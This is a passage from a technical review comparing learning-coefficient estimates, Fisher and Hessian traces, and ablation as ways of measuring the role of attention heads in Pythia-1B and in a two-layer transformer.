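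The negative estimates and the large displacements have different causes. At 89% of the scored positions, an opening bracket would also have been a legal continuation. The loss counted only closing brackets, so a model could probably lower it just by predicting closing brackets more often. The checkpoint was therefore not a minimum of that loss, and the estimates might have been less negative on ordinary training text. But the chains moved far mostly because of the noise, so changing the text would do little to reduce the displacements.

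Stronger localization keeps the chains close to the trained weights but reduces the loss's influence on the draws. To hold the displacement to 5% of the typical weight size, $\gamma$ must be about 700,000. Even with $n\beta=636$, the loss then constrains the chain as strongly as the localization term does only in directions with a curvature above about 1,100. The draws are almost the same as random noise around the trained weights, which Ji and colleagues describe as sampling only the prior. When the loss is the KL divergence from the original predictions, averaging it over such noise gives the Fisher trace times a constant, so the SGLD chain adds no information beyond that trace.

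### Agreement with compressibility

Rounding experiments by Urdshals and colleagues suggest that SGLD estimates are still informative in large models. Checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer rounding. Before rounding, the researchers clipped each model's weights to the range that gave the lowest loss after rounding. Over the checkpoints they included, a linear fit between the estimate and the number of rounding levels needed had an $R^2$ of about 0.98.

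Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with higher estimates generally tolerated less compression, but in Pythia-6.9B the relation flattened late in training. Checkpoints with higher estimates also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. When the noise had the same absolute size for all weights, the pattern was more complicated, possibly because the weights changed in size during training. Removing random heads gave curves too irregular to compare.

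The theory behind the comparison says that the number of bits needed per weight is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon ,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rise in loss. For a billion weights, an estimate of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight, when even choosing between two values takes one bit. The formula leaves out constants and holds only for small tolerances, so this is a rough comparison. It still suggests that the experiments support the trend in the estimates over training and not their absolute size.

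Rounding also shifts every weight by a small, roughly random amount, much as the noise in SGLD does. Two measures of how well a model tolerates such shifts would probably agree even if neither came close to the true coefficient. The result is good evidence that whole-model estimates track sensitivity to perturbations of a realistic size, which is what matters for compression, but weaker evidence that they measure the exponent in the volume law.

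The two sets of experiments also used different samplers and settings.

| Experiment | Sampler | Step size | Inverse temperature | Localization | Chains and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdshals and colleagues, all of Pythia-1B | Preconditioned SGLD | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 30 | 300 | 4 × 100 |
| Ji and colleagues, sweep of heads | SGLD | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 1.77 | 0.012 | 2 × 160 |
| Ji and colleagues, standard settings | SGLD | $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ | 636 or 1,700 | 100 | 2 × 160 |
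| Ji and colleagues, final checkpoint | Metropolis | None | 1,000 | 100, in relative units | 4 × 768 |

Preconditioned SGLD adapts each weight's step size to the size of its recent gradients. Without this adjustment, the settings that Urdshals and colleagues chose for Pythia-1B would move a typical weight by about 0.045. The smaller step size in the displacement tests corresponds to about 0.038, and all of those chains left the region. The preconditioned chains could well have left it too, but this is uncertain because the displacement tests used only the plain update.

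### Samplers that preserve the predictions

For their final-checkpoint measurements, Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with a Metropolis sampler, which proposes a new setting and then decides whether to accept it. From a displacement $u$, it proposes

$$u'=\sqrt{1-a^2}\,u+a\,r\,\xi ,$$

where $r=1/\sqrt\gamma$ is the spread of the weights, $a$ is the size of the jump and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. The sampler always accepts a proposal that lowers the excess loss $K$. It accepts one that raises it with probability $e^{-\tau(K(u')-K(u))}$ and otherwise stays where it is. This rule needs no gradients and leaves the localized posterior exactly unchanged, so there is no error from the step size. The researchers measured loss by the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which rules out negative estimates.

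With $r$ at 10% of the typical weight size and $\tau=1{,}000$, all 288 runs (144 components on two kinds of text) passed the convergence checks. But the resulting ranking of components was almost the same as the ranking by Fisher trace, a simpler curvature calculation (correlation at least 0.997). The soft-count formula predicts this agreement, because $\tau/\gamma$ is only 10 at these settings.

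A higher inverse temperature should turn the estimate into a count of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues tried this for seven components at six checkpoints with a third sampler, which combined gradients with the Metropolis rule. They ran 630 pairs, each with one run on the actual loss and one on its quadratic approximation. Both runs passed the convergence check in 405 pairs. Most of the failures came at inverse temperatures of 100,000 or more, where the estimate would come closest to the true coefficient. In that range, the steepest directions force the sampler to take tiny steps, so it explores the flatter directions too slowly.

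### Measuring curvature without sampling

The alternatives to sampling start from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a head with two million weights, $H$ has four trillion entries, so researchers do not write it out. They can still compute $Hz$ for any vector $z$ by taking the dot product of the loss gradient with $z$ and differentiating the result with respect to the weights.

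The Hessian trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. To estimate it, a researcher draws random vectors whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and averages $z^\top Hz$. With two weights,

$$z^\top Hz=H_{11}z_1^2+2H_{12}z_1z_2+H_{22}z_2^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero, and the other two average to $H_{11}+H_{22}$, which is the trace. If the weights are not at a minimum, some curvatures can be negative and cancel positive ones.

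The Fisher trace applies the same calculation to the KL divergence from the model's own predictions, which has no negative curvature at the trained weights. Ji and colleagues averaged over 64 random directions for each component at each checkpoint. A common substitute, the empirical Fisher trace, averages the squared length of the loss gradient over the tokens that occur in the text. The two can differ a lot. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds between two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9. The Fisher trace is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. If the text always continues with the first token, the empirical version is $0.1^2=0.01$. The two are equal only if the first token occurs 90% of the time.

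Gain Fisher measures the effect of changes in a single direction, scaling the head's whole output up or down. Ji and colleagues multiplied the output by $1+g$ and $1-g$, with $g=0.0025$, then added the two KL divergences and divided by $g^2$. They repeated this with $g$ halved as a check.

The Hessian rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. When the loss is quadratic, the learning coefficient is half this rank, so in theory the rank is the most natural of these measures. Wang and colleagues found the rank hard to estimate reliably, and it did not clearly reflect the changes they saw in their two-layer model. In a large network, many curvatures are tiny but not exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. In Pythia-1B, the curvatures are spread continuously, so the estimated rank can depend heavily on the threshold.

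Lanczos quadrature approximates the whole distribution of curvatures, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. The method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix repeatedly and uses the results to build a small matrix with a similar distribution. Ji and colleagues used four random starting vectors, with 32 multiplications each. They could then calculate the soft count at any temperature from the resulting distribution, without sampling weights. At the final checkpoint and $\tau/\gamma=10^6$, the count varied by only about 1.4% between starting vectors.

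In the two-layer model, the Hessian trace worked best of the three alternatives Wang and colleagues tried. It picked out similar stages of training and separated groups of heads. The Fisher trace mostly agreed with it but was noisier because of how they estimated it. They still prefer the learning coefficient, partly because it reflects features of the loss that second derivatives miss, such as a direction where the loss rises as $u^4$.

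In Pythia-1B, the non-quadratic part of the loss had almost no effect on the estimate close to the trained weights. Ji and colleagues sampled weights from the region where the predictions stay nearly the same and compared the actual loss with its quadratic approximation. At $\tau/\gamma=10{,}000$, the non-quadratic part accounted for a median of 0.032% of the estimate. In a separate test with a spread of 40% of the typical weight size, the non-quadratic part raised the estimates for some MLP blocks by 30% or more, but those samples were outside that region.

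## How perturbing weights relates to replacing outputs

Shift a head's trained weights $w^*$ by a small amount $u$. On a text $x$, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta o(x;u)=o(x;u)-o(x;0).$$

Now restore the trained weights, run the model on $x$ again, and add $\Delta o$ to the head's output at every token position. Ji and colleagues prove that the two runs give the same predictions:

$$p_{w^*+u}(\cdot\mid x)=p_{w^*}^{\,\text{patch}[\Delta o(u)]}(\cdot\mid x).$$

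The two runs give the same final prediction because everything before the head is the same in both, and the patch makes the head's output the same too. Each later component then has the same weights and receives the same input, so it produces the same output.

Ji and colleagues checked the identity on one head and one MLP block of Pythia-1B, using weight settings from their sampler. The patched model reproduced every log-probability exactly for the MLP block and to within about 0.00002 for the head, a difference due to rounding.

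The identity also lets researchers test what information a weight perturbation disturbs. One test on the layer-14 head used only the part of $\Delta o$ in three directions that separate the logits of the four closing brackets. On artificial bracket sequences, inserting this part produced 67% as much KL divergence as inserting the whole change, while random subspaces of 94 dimensions produced 3–4%. On brackets in natural text, the three directions produced only 5%, so most of the effect there came from other parts of the output.

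### Ablation as one long step

Any change to a head's weights is equivalent to some replacement of its output, but only some replacements can be produced by changing the weights. Zero ablation is one of these, because changing the output weights from $W_O$ to $(1+g)W_O$ scales the head's whole output by $1+g$, and setting $g=-1$ removes it.

Global mean ablation can also be done by changing weights if the model's heads have a value bias, a constant vector $b_V$ added to every value. Setting $W_V=0$ makes every value equal to $b_V$. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head then outputs $W_Ob_V$ at every position, and $b_V$ can be chosen to make this the mean output. Per-position mean ablation usually has no equivalent weight change, because the weights would have to produce an output that depends on position but not on the text. Resampling ablation has no equivalent weight change because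 it uses information from a different text.

An estimate of the learning coefficient, by contrast, averages over many steps that the researcher does not choose individually. These steps differ from ablation in both length and direction. If each weight in Pythia-1B is measured in units of the typical weight in its matrix, zeroing a head's 524,288 output weights is a step of length $\sqrt{524{,}288}\approx724$. In the Metropolis measurements, each of the head's 2,097,920 weights moves by about 0.1, so a typical step has length 145. That step is a fifth as long as the ablation step and almost perpendicular to it. It moves about 0.1 along the ablation direction, or one seven-thousandth of the distance to complete removal.

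Some methods lie between perturbing weights and replacing outputs. For example, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for directions in a network's weights that can be ablated on some inputs. The learning coefficient, by contrast, counts a direction as free only if moving the weights along it has little effect on the loss over the whole data distribution.

### Half the number of constraints

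To connect the coefficient to the model's responses, Ji and colleagues collect all the changes that a weight shift $u$ causes in the model's log-odds, over every scored position and every possible next token, into one long vector $G(u)$. The Jacobian of $G$ is the matrix of its first derivatives, with one column for each weight. Its rank $\varrho$ is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can move the predictions. The proposition is that if the rank is the same everywhere near the trained weights, then

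$$\lambda=\frac{\varrho}{2}.$$

The proof has two steps. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so for small changes the KL divergence $K$ lies between two fixed multiples of the squared length of $G$:

$$b\,\lVert G(u)\rVert^2\le K(u)\le B\,\lVert G(u)\rVert^2 .$$

When the rank is constant, a smooth change of coordinates turns $G$ into $(s_1,\dots,s_\varrho,0,\dots,0)$. The divergence $K$ then behaves like $s_1^2+\dots+s_\varrho^2$, and the remaining coordinates have no effect on it. The volume of settings with $K<\varepsilon$ therefore shrinks as $\varepsilon^{\varrho/2}$, and the change of coordinates does not alter the exponent.

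*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example of the same count in a small network with known coefficients. The coefficient rises from 7 at one solution to 8.5 at another, because the second solution fixes three weights that the first leaves free.

The proposition applies only where the rank is constant. It does not cover the earlier case where fixing $y=0$ leaves the error $x^4$ and a coefficient of 1/4. The response there is $x^2$, and its derivative, $2x$, has rank 0 at the minimum and rank 1 right beside it. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists such quartic directions, and zero-loss sets that cross themselves, among the complications for a simple count of free directions. Half the rank of the loss's second-derivative matrix is still a lower bound on the coefficient, as Wang and colleagues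 point out. Near a minimum, a change of coordinates splits the loss into a quadratic part and a remainder that depends on other variables. The coefficients of the two parts add, and the remainder's cannot be negative.

### The Fisher trace and the gain Fisher

The rank counts constraints and leaves out how strong they are. To measure strength, consider any small change $\delta(x)$ in the head's output. To leading order, its effect on the predictions is

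$$K\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\delta(x)^\top S(x)\,\delta(x)\right]=\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert_S^2 .$$

Ji and colleagues call the matrix $S(x)$ a metric, meaning a rule for measuring length. It depends on everything after the head. It assigns a large length to output changes that alter the predictions a lot and zero length to changes that have no effect on later components.

If weight $i$ moves by $u_i$, the output changes by about $u_i\,\partial o/\partial u_i$, so the curvature in that direction is $\lVert\partial o/\partial u_i\rVert_S^2$. Scaling the whole output by $1+g$ changes it by $g\,o$, so the curvature with respect to $g$ is $\lVert o\rVert_S^2$. Therefore

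$$\text{Fisher trace}=\sum_i\left\lVert\frac{\partial o}{\partial u_i}\right\rVert_S^2,\qquad \text{gain Fisher}=\lVert o\rVert_S^2 .$$

Both quantities are squared lengths under the same metric. If later components come to depend more on the head, a given change in its output shifts the predictions further, so $S$ grows and both quantities tend to grow with it. This is the main reason to expect weight geometry and ablation to agree.

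The Fisher trace and the gain Fisher can still change independently, because the Fisher trace depends on how strongly the output responds to each weight, while the gain Fisher depends on how large the output already is. For example, consider the $5+x$ head, with output $a+bx$. Suppose the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at $k$ times the head's output, where $k$ represents how much the rest of the model relies on the head. The KL divergence is then half the squared shift of the centre.

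| Head | Coefficient | Fisher trace | Gain Fisher | KL, zero ablation | KL, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5+x$, $k=1$ | 1 | 2 | 26 | 13 | 0.5 |
| $5+x$, $k=3$ | 1 | 18 | 234 | 117 | 4.5 |
| $50+x$, $k=1$ | 1 | 2 | 2,501 | 1,250.5 | 0.5 |
| $5+x$, $k=1$, $x$ always $+1$ | 1/2 | 2 | 36 | 18 | 0 |

Tripling the model's reliance on the head multiplies every quantity except the coefficient by nine. Raising the constant to 50 changes only the gain Fisher and the zero-ablation score. When $x$ never varies, the coefficient halves, but the Fisher trace stays at 2.

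### Where the link breaks

The table shows that the number of constraints is a poor measure of the size of an effect. A head can have one constraint that the whole prediction depends on, or thousands that each matter slightly. The coefficient also does not show whether a head helps or harms the model, because it cannot be negative. A loss-based ablation score, by contrast, is negative when removing the head improves predictions.

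The Fisher trace also differs from an ablation by adding up the effects of about two million directions, while an ablation follows only one. In Pythia-1B, weight geometry and ablation agreed much less on natural text than on artificial brackets. The disagreement remained when Ji and colleagues moved each output only 1% of the way towards its replacement, so the size of an ablation step cannot be the main cause.

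Step size can matter a great deal in other cases. Suppose a head alone sets the log-odds between two tokens. If it sets them to 1, the preferred token has a probability of 0.73. Half the gain Fisher, which is the KL divergence that removing the head would cause if the divergence stayed quadratic, is 0.098, and the actual divergence is 0.111. If the head sets the log-odds to 6, the probability is 0.9975, the quadratic estimate is 0.044, and the actual divergence is 0.68. When the model is nearly certain, a small change in the log-odds hardly affects the probabilities, but removing the head leaves the two tokens equally likely. The quadratic estimate can also be too high. For example, a backup head that switches on only once the original signal has almost gone reduces the ablation score without affecting the gain Fisher.

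Redundancy makes a group's ablation score larger than the sum of its members' scores, and its learning coefficient smaller than the sum of theirs. Suppose two heads each write 1, later components use only the sum, and the KL divergence is half the squared change in that sum. Removing one head gives a divergence of 0.5 and removing both gives 2, twice the total of the single scores. The learning coefficient, as in the earlier $(u+v)^2$ case, is 1/2 for each head alone and also for the pair, half the total of the single coefficients. Ji and colleagues prove that when the loss is quadratic, the joint estimate of the learning coefficient for a group never exceeds the sum of its members' estimates, and they found both patterns in the first-layer heads of Pythia-1B.

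Perfect substitutes, such as the earlier pair whose combined output is $a+b-ab$, are harder to detect because each has a coefficient of 0 while the other stays at 1. If the loss also includes runs in which $b$ is ablated, the output in those runs is just $a$, which has to equal 1, and the coefficient of $a$ rises to 1/2. A coefficient computed only from ordinary runs does not reflect this increase. Ji and colleagues note that two networks can make identical predictions in normal use and still respond differently to interventions on their internal parts.

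### Is the coefficient better grounded?

Wang and colleagues argue that ablations lack the theoretical grounding of the weight-refined coefficient, and they see the many competing kinds of ablation as a sign of this. The exact coefficient is precisely defined without a replacement value, and it controls how Bayesian learning balances accuracy against complexity.

It is also unchanged by a smooth, reversible rewriting of the weights. This gives it no advantage over ablation, because ablation scores depend only on the head's output and so do not change either. The gain Fisher is also unchanged. For the one-number head whose value and output weights must multiply to 6, the total curvature was 26 at $(2,3)$ and 74 at $(1,6)$, but the curvature with respect to scaling the output is 72 at both.

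The practical estimates have weaker support than the exact coefficient. Lau and colleagues stress that the invariance holds only in the limit, and that the volume of low-loss settings at any fixed tolerance depends on the coordinates. They conjecture that their localized estimator targets the true coefficient under suitable conditions on the localization strength, but leave the proof to future work. A researcher estimating a head's coefficient must also choose a temperature, a radius for the perturbations and units for the weights. In Pythia-1B, changing the units and radius together noticeably altered how well the estimates agreed with ablation. These choices are harder to interpret than the choice in ablation between replacing an output with zero and replacing it with its mean.

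There is also a limit to what the exact coefficient means. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),$$

where $f_1$ simply returns its input and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. At $w=1$, the model computes the simple function and has a coefficient of 1/2. At $w=0$, it computes the lookup table and has a coefficient of only 1/16, because nearby weights change the output by $w^8$, which is tiny. The coefficient measures how precisely this particular model must set its weights, and that can differ from how complicated the function is. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and think the coefficient may depend less on the architecture in real neural networks.

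Ablation has its own theoretical basis in the study of cause and effect. Geiger and colleagues have developed causal abstraction as a foundation for interpretability. It defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then checks that intervening on either one has the same effect. Suppose the researcher hypothesizes that a head's output represents the type of the innermost open bracket. The researcher runs the model on a text with an open "(" and inserts the head's output from a text with an open "[". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now predict "]".

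Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by changing what should not matter if the hypothesis is true. In the same example, the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a random text that has the same type of open bracket. If only the bracket type matters, performance should hardly change. Ordinary resampling ablation is the special case in which the hypothesis is that nothing about the head's output matters.

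In both methods, the choice of replacement value determines what is being tested. Inserting an output from a text with a different bracket tests the effect of the bracket type, and inserting one from a text with the same bracket tests the effect of everything else. Researchers use the variety of ablations that Wang and colleagues criticise partly because they are asking different questions. The criticism applies better when a score from zero or mean ablation is presented as a head's general importance, because the theory does not single out either value and the head may never produce either one.

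The gain Fisher implicitly uses zero as a replacement value, although Ji and colleagues suggest it as a measure of a component's role that needs none. It avoids the large, unfamiliar changes of a full ablation, but shrinking an output by 1% is the same as moving it 1% of the way to zero. For a small step from the output $o$ towards a general replacement $a$, the corresponding curvature is $\lVert a-o\rVert_S^2$. With $k=1$, a small step towards the mean gives 1 for both the $5+x$ and the $50+x$ head, whereas the gain Fisher gives 26 and 2,501 because it steps towards zero.

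## Sorting heads into types in a two-layer transformer

If the learning coefficient reflects what a head does, heads of the same type should have similar coefficients. Wang and colleagues tested this on all 16 heads of a small transformer, then ran ablations and measured Hessian traces on the same heads.

The three-million-parameter model has eight heads in each layer and no MLP blocks. Its vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's. It comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), which followed such models through training. This one trained for about 50,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and went through five stages. It learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer multigrams. Previous-token heads developed between about steps 6,500 and 8,500, followed by the induction heads. The model converged in the last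 stage.

### How the heads got their labels

Wang and colleagues identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from their attention patterns alone, and classified every other head as a multigram head. To see what each head contributed, they mean-ablated it and searched 100,000 training texts for the 1,000 token positions where the loss rose most. A program then checked each position for an induction pattern, a bracket pattern, a phrase with gaps or a contiguous phrase, in that order.

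| Type | Heads |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 |
| Current-token | 0:5 |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 |
| Multigram, other phrases | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

Each head's label was the pattern that explained the largest share of its positions, even if that share was small. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the positions for head 1:5, 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. The bracket category is also broad, and includes 1:3 even though that head mostly completes constructions such as "neither … nor" and "most … ever". The researchers also read through the positions by hand and concluded that many of the unexplained ones for 0:7 were bracket patterns that the program had missed.

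### Curves and clusters

Wang and colleagues estimated each head's wrLLC at checkpoints throughout training. The curves started out similar and gradually separated. Heads of the same type tended to have curves with similar heights, shapes and turning points. In layer 1, the induction and bracket heads ended with lower coefficients than the heads that store phrases.

To check this impression, the researchers clustered the curves, treating each layer separately. Their main method was K-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each curve to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its curves, and repeats until the groups stop changing. They joined two curves for each head, one computed on the Pile and one on computer code from GitHub. With $T$ checkpoints, the squared distance between heads $h$ and $h'$ is

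$$d(h,h')^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(\hat\lambda_h^{\text{Pile}}(t)-\hat\lambda_{h'}^{\text{Pile}}(t)\big)^2+\big(\hat\lambda_h^{\text{code}}(t)-\hat\lambda_{h'}^{\text{code}}(t)\big)^2\Big].$$

Two heads are therefore close only if their coefficients are similar at most checkpoints and on both kinds of text. The researchers also tried three other algorithms. One can stretch curves in time, one merges the most similar groups step by step, and one compares the shapes of the curves, ignoring their height and scale.

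In layer 1, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. A random split of the eight heads into a pair and a group of six would do this 1 time in 28, or about 4% of the time. With four clusters, the multigram heads divided into three pairs, one of which was the two bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5. Random pairing would put those two together one time in five. The other pairs, 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, did not match any obvious difference in what the heads do.

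With two clusters in layer 0, the multigram head 0:0 was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:0 or the current-token head separated from that group, depending on the algorithm. The next head to separate was 0:7, the bracket head. Wang and colleagues describe the clusters as coinciding with the head types, which is fair for layer 1, but in layer 0 the match depends more on the choice of algorithm and number of clusters.

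The curves cover the whole of training, but the labels describe only what the heads do at the end, and several heads changed roles during training. Heads 0:1 and 0:4, which later became previous-token heads, were still helping to complete simple phrases at step 8,500. Early in training, 0:0 predicted "ago" after spans of time such as "two years", but by the end 1:0 did this instead. So the clusters group heads with similar histories, and empirically those heads tend to end up in similar roles.

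### Coefficients and stored phrases

Wang and colleagues counted more stored phrases in the multigram heads with higher final coefficients. This fits with interpreting the coefficient as a description length, since a longer list of phrases takes more bits to describe.

The count is the number of different patterns among the 1,000 positions that mean ablation harmed most, so it cannot exceed 1,000 and is not a full inventory of what a head has stored. Bracket heads will also have low counts almost by definition, because the counting rule for brackets uses only the opening and closing tokens. A thousand cases of ")" closing "(" therefore count as one pattern, whereas a thousand different three-word phrases count as a thousand.

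The counting rule does not explain why bracket heads have low coefficients, so it is still informative that their coefficients are lower than those of heads that store miscellaneous phrases. But some of the correlation between coefficients and counts probably comes from this one difference, and there are only 11 multigram heads. Because the count comes from mean ablation, the correlation shows that the two methods agree but cannot show that the coefficient is better.

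### Three further training runs

Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting weights. The special heads ended up in different places, and two of the runs had only one previous-token head and one induction head.

| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:5 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Second | 0:6 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
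| Third | 0:2 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| Fourth | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

This variation also occurs in other runs. In a note that Olsson and colleagues include, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that his own two-layer models reliably formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

The researchers assigned each head in the new runs to the cluster from the original run that best matched the shape of its curve, rather than clustering the new runs from scratch. This put most heads in the right group. They mention two exceptions, both in layer 0. In the second run, a previous-token head was grouped as a current-token head, and in the third, the current-token head did not stand out from the rest.

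This is the strongest evidence in the comparison, because nobody could adjust the clusters to suit the new heads. It also shows that the method doesn't depend on a head's position in the layer, since head 1:0 is the induction head in the second run but a multigram head in the original. The labels for the new runs are less detailed, though, as the researchers say only that the remaining heads seem to be multigram heads.

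In the original run, the LLC of the full model fell while the previous-token heads were developing, but in some of the new runs it did not. The LLCs of the multigram heads still began to fall at about the same stage in every run. Curves for individual heads may therefore be more consistent across runs than the curve for the full model.

### Ablating the same heads

Wang and colleagues also followed every head through training with zero, mean and resampling ablation, recording the rise in loss. For resampling, they replaced the head's output on each text in a batch of 25 with its output on another text in the batch. The ablation curves separated many of the same heads, but not always equally well.

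| Head | wrLLC | Ablation | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Higher than the other layer-0 multigram heads, with a similar curve | Much higher, with a different shape, until the last stage | Peaks at about the same time as the other layer-0 multigram heads |
| 0:1, 0:4 | Similar to each other | Rise while induction heads develop | Long plateau |
| 0:5 | Clearly distinct | Rises, peaks and falls, most clearly under resampling | Distinct in size alone |
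| 1:6 | Clusters with 1:7 | Less distinct, though not shaped like a multigram head | Could pass for a multigram head |
| 1:7 | Clusters with 1:6 | Clear rise while induction heads develop | Peaks later than the others |

The largest disagreement is over head 0:0. At step 8,500, this head spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, which no other head is known to have done. By the end of training, it had become an ordinary multigram head. Wang and colleagues conclude that ablation better reveals the head's unusual early role, while the wrLLC better reveals its ordinary final one.

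The first of these conclusions is well supported. The case for the wrLLC is weaker, because by the last stage the ablation score of head 0:0 had also settled close to those of the other layer-0 multigram heads. The wrLLC curves also did not reliably group 0:0 with those heads, since the clustering algorithms put it either with the previous-token heads or on its own.

The wrLLC's advantage over ablation is clearer for heads 1:6 and 0:5. All four clustering algorithms grouped 1:6 with the other induction head, while its ablation curve showed the resemblance only weakly. The wrLLC also distinguished 0:5, the current-token head, more clearly than ablation did. Such differences help in deciding which heads to study, but a distinctive curve alone is not enough to determine a head's role.

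Head 1:3 showed a peak only under zero ablation, around the time the previous-token heads began to develop. The head's output was probably nearly the same on every text at that point, and only zero ablation removes a constant output. The peak could also have arisen because zero was unlike the head's usual output and disrupted the model. Either way, a researcher using only zero ablation might have mistaken the peak for a temporary specialisation.

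The two methods agreed closely on when the induction heads formed. On code, the coefficient of 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. To check the order, the researchers measured in-context learning, meaning how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. When they ablated 1:7, this benefit developed at about the time 1:6's coefficient peaked, and when they ablated 1:6, it developed around the peak for 1:7. The ablation results linked the peaks to the use of earlier text, which the coefficient alone would not have shown.

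Of the three ablations, resampling separated the types of head most clearly. Ranking the heads by final resampling score also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by final wrLLC. The researchers found little practical difference between the ablations, so they used mean ablation for most of their other experiments.

At the end of training, resampling ablation ranks this model's heads in nearly the same order as the wrLLC, and it usually takes less compute. The wrLLC therefore adds little for a researcher who only wants to rank the heads of a finished model. Any advantage it has in this model must come from the shape of its curves.

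### Sorting by Hessian trace

The heads also ranked similarly by final Hessian trace. Wang and colleagues estimated each trace from 100 texts and 50 random directions, and the results hardly depended on those numbers. By contrast, they found that the LLC's sampler settings needed careful tuning.

The trace separated the heads in layer 0 fairly well. Its main failure was in layer 1, where the induction head 1:6 looked much like the multigram heads. The curves were also unstable. They often showed a noisy plateau where the wrLLC had a clear peak, which made it hard to tell when a head had changed. The traces were even noisier on code, but some earlier runs with less computation had given cleaner results, so the researchers treat the code results as inconclusive.

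The soft count explains why the trace and the wrLLC can broadly agree but still differ. A steep direction adds at most 1/2 to the wrLLC estimate, but it adds its whole curvature to the trace. Suppose one head has a single direction with a curvature of 5,000, roughly the largest value found anywhere in the model during training, and another has 1,000 directions with a curvature of 5 each. Both have a trace of 5,000, but with the sampler settings used here, their wrLLC estimates would be about 0.5 and 214. A few very steep directions can therefore dominate the trace, and small changes in them may account for some of its instability.

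Wang and colleagues say that the LLC gives a clearer picture of development than the trace, partly because the whole-model trace did not show the boundary between learning multigrams and developing previous-token heads. But that boundary is a turning point in the whole-model LLC, so this test favours the LLC from the start. The trace's instability and its trouble with 1:6 are better reasons to prefer the wrLLC, because they do not depend on where the stages begin and end.

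### How much the clustering proves

Wang and colleagues hope that tracking how heads develop may eventually replace detailed analysis of individual heads. Their results support the narrower claim that, in this architecture, wrLLC curves contain enough information to separate induction heads from multigram heads, and usually to separate the special heads in layer 0.

Although ablation was used in the labelling, the main result is not circular, because attention patterns identify the five special heads and the wrLLC uses neither attention patterns nor ablation. The finer labels depend more on ablation. The bracket category and the phrase counts both depend on which positions were most harmed by mean ablation, so a different ablation could have produced different subtypes.

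The way the researchers chose the number of clusters is a more serious weakness. They looked at the curves and settled on three or four clusters for layer 0 and two or four for layer 1. They had tried three standard scores for judging clusters but found them unhelpful, probably because there were only eight curves per layer. Someone who already knows the head types can easily prefer a number of clusters that reproduces them. This matters little for the induction heads, which separate at the first split under every algorithm, but it matters a lot for layer 0, where the result changes with the algorithm.

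The method also needs the training history. In the published version of their paper, Wang and colleagues write that they could not have clustered the heads without seeing how they changed during training; an earlier draft said only that they could not have done so "confidently". Heads of different types can end training with similar values. Bracket heads and induction heads, for example, both finish with fairly low coefficients. These results therefore give little reason to expect that a single wrLLC value would identify a head's type in a model released without its checkpoints.

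The comparison with ablation is also uneven. Wang and colleagues clustered the wrLLC curves with four algorithms but report no clustering of the ablation curves, which they judged by eye. The wrLLC clustering also used a second set of curves computed on code, where induction is especially useful. Ablation scores on code might have separated the induction heads just as well.

A fair test would run the same algorithms, with the same number of clusters, on resampling curves from the Pile and from code, then apply the results to the other three training runs. Ablation could plausibly do well, because the induction heads develop later than the multigram heads and almost any measure that responds when a head becomes useful should give them a distinctive curve. If ablation did equally well, the clusters would show that different types of head develop at different times, but not that measuring their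 geometry is the best way to detect those differences.

### Can a rise or fall in the curve be trusted?

Wang and colleagues also interpret individual curves, associating a rising coefficient with a head storing more information and a falling one with simplification or a change of role. For the bracket head 0:7, this interpretation led them to infer a change that path patching then supported.

An experiment posted on a discussion forum in 2026 challenges the general practice. It used very small networks that have no attention heads and must pass several rarely active features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. In the textbook case, the network reaches a plateau and then suddenly begins to use the second dimension fully. The effective rank of its weights, a measure of how many dimensions they use, jumps from about 1.81 to 2. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than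 at randomly chosen points in the same run. But only about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings had a clean jump.

The experimenter then made the features less sparse, so that the network kept just two of them and no jump occurred. If changes in the LLC reflected the formation of new structure, the LLC should have drifted less than under the standard settings, but it drifted about three times as much. In the standard runs, features emerged around step 700, while the measurable effect on the LLC came later, with the jump in rank.

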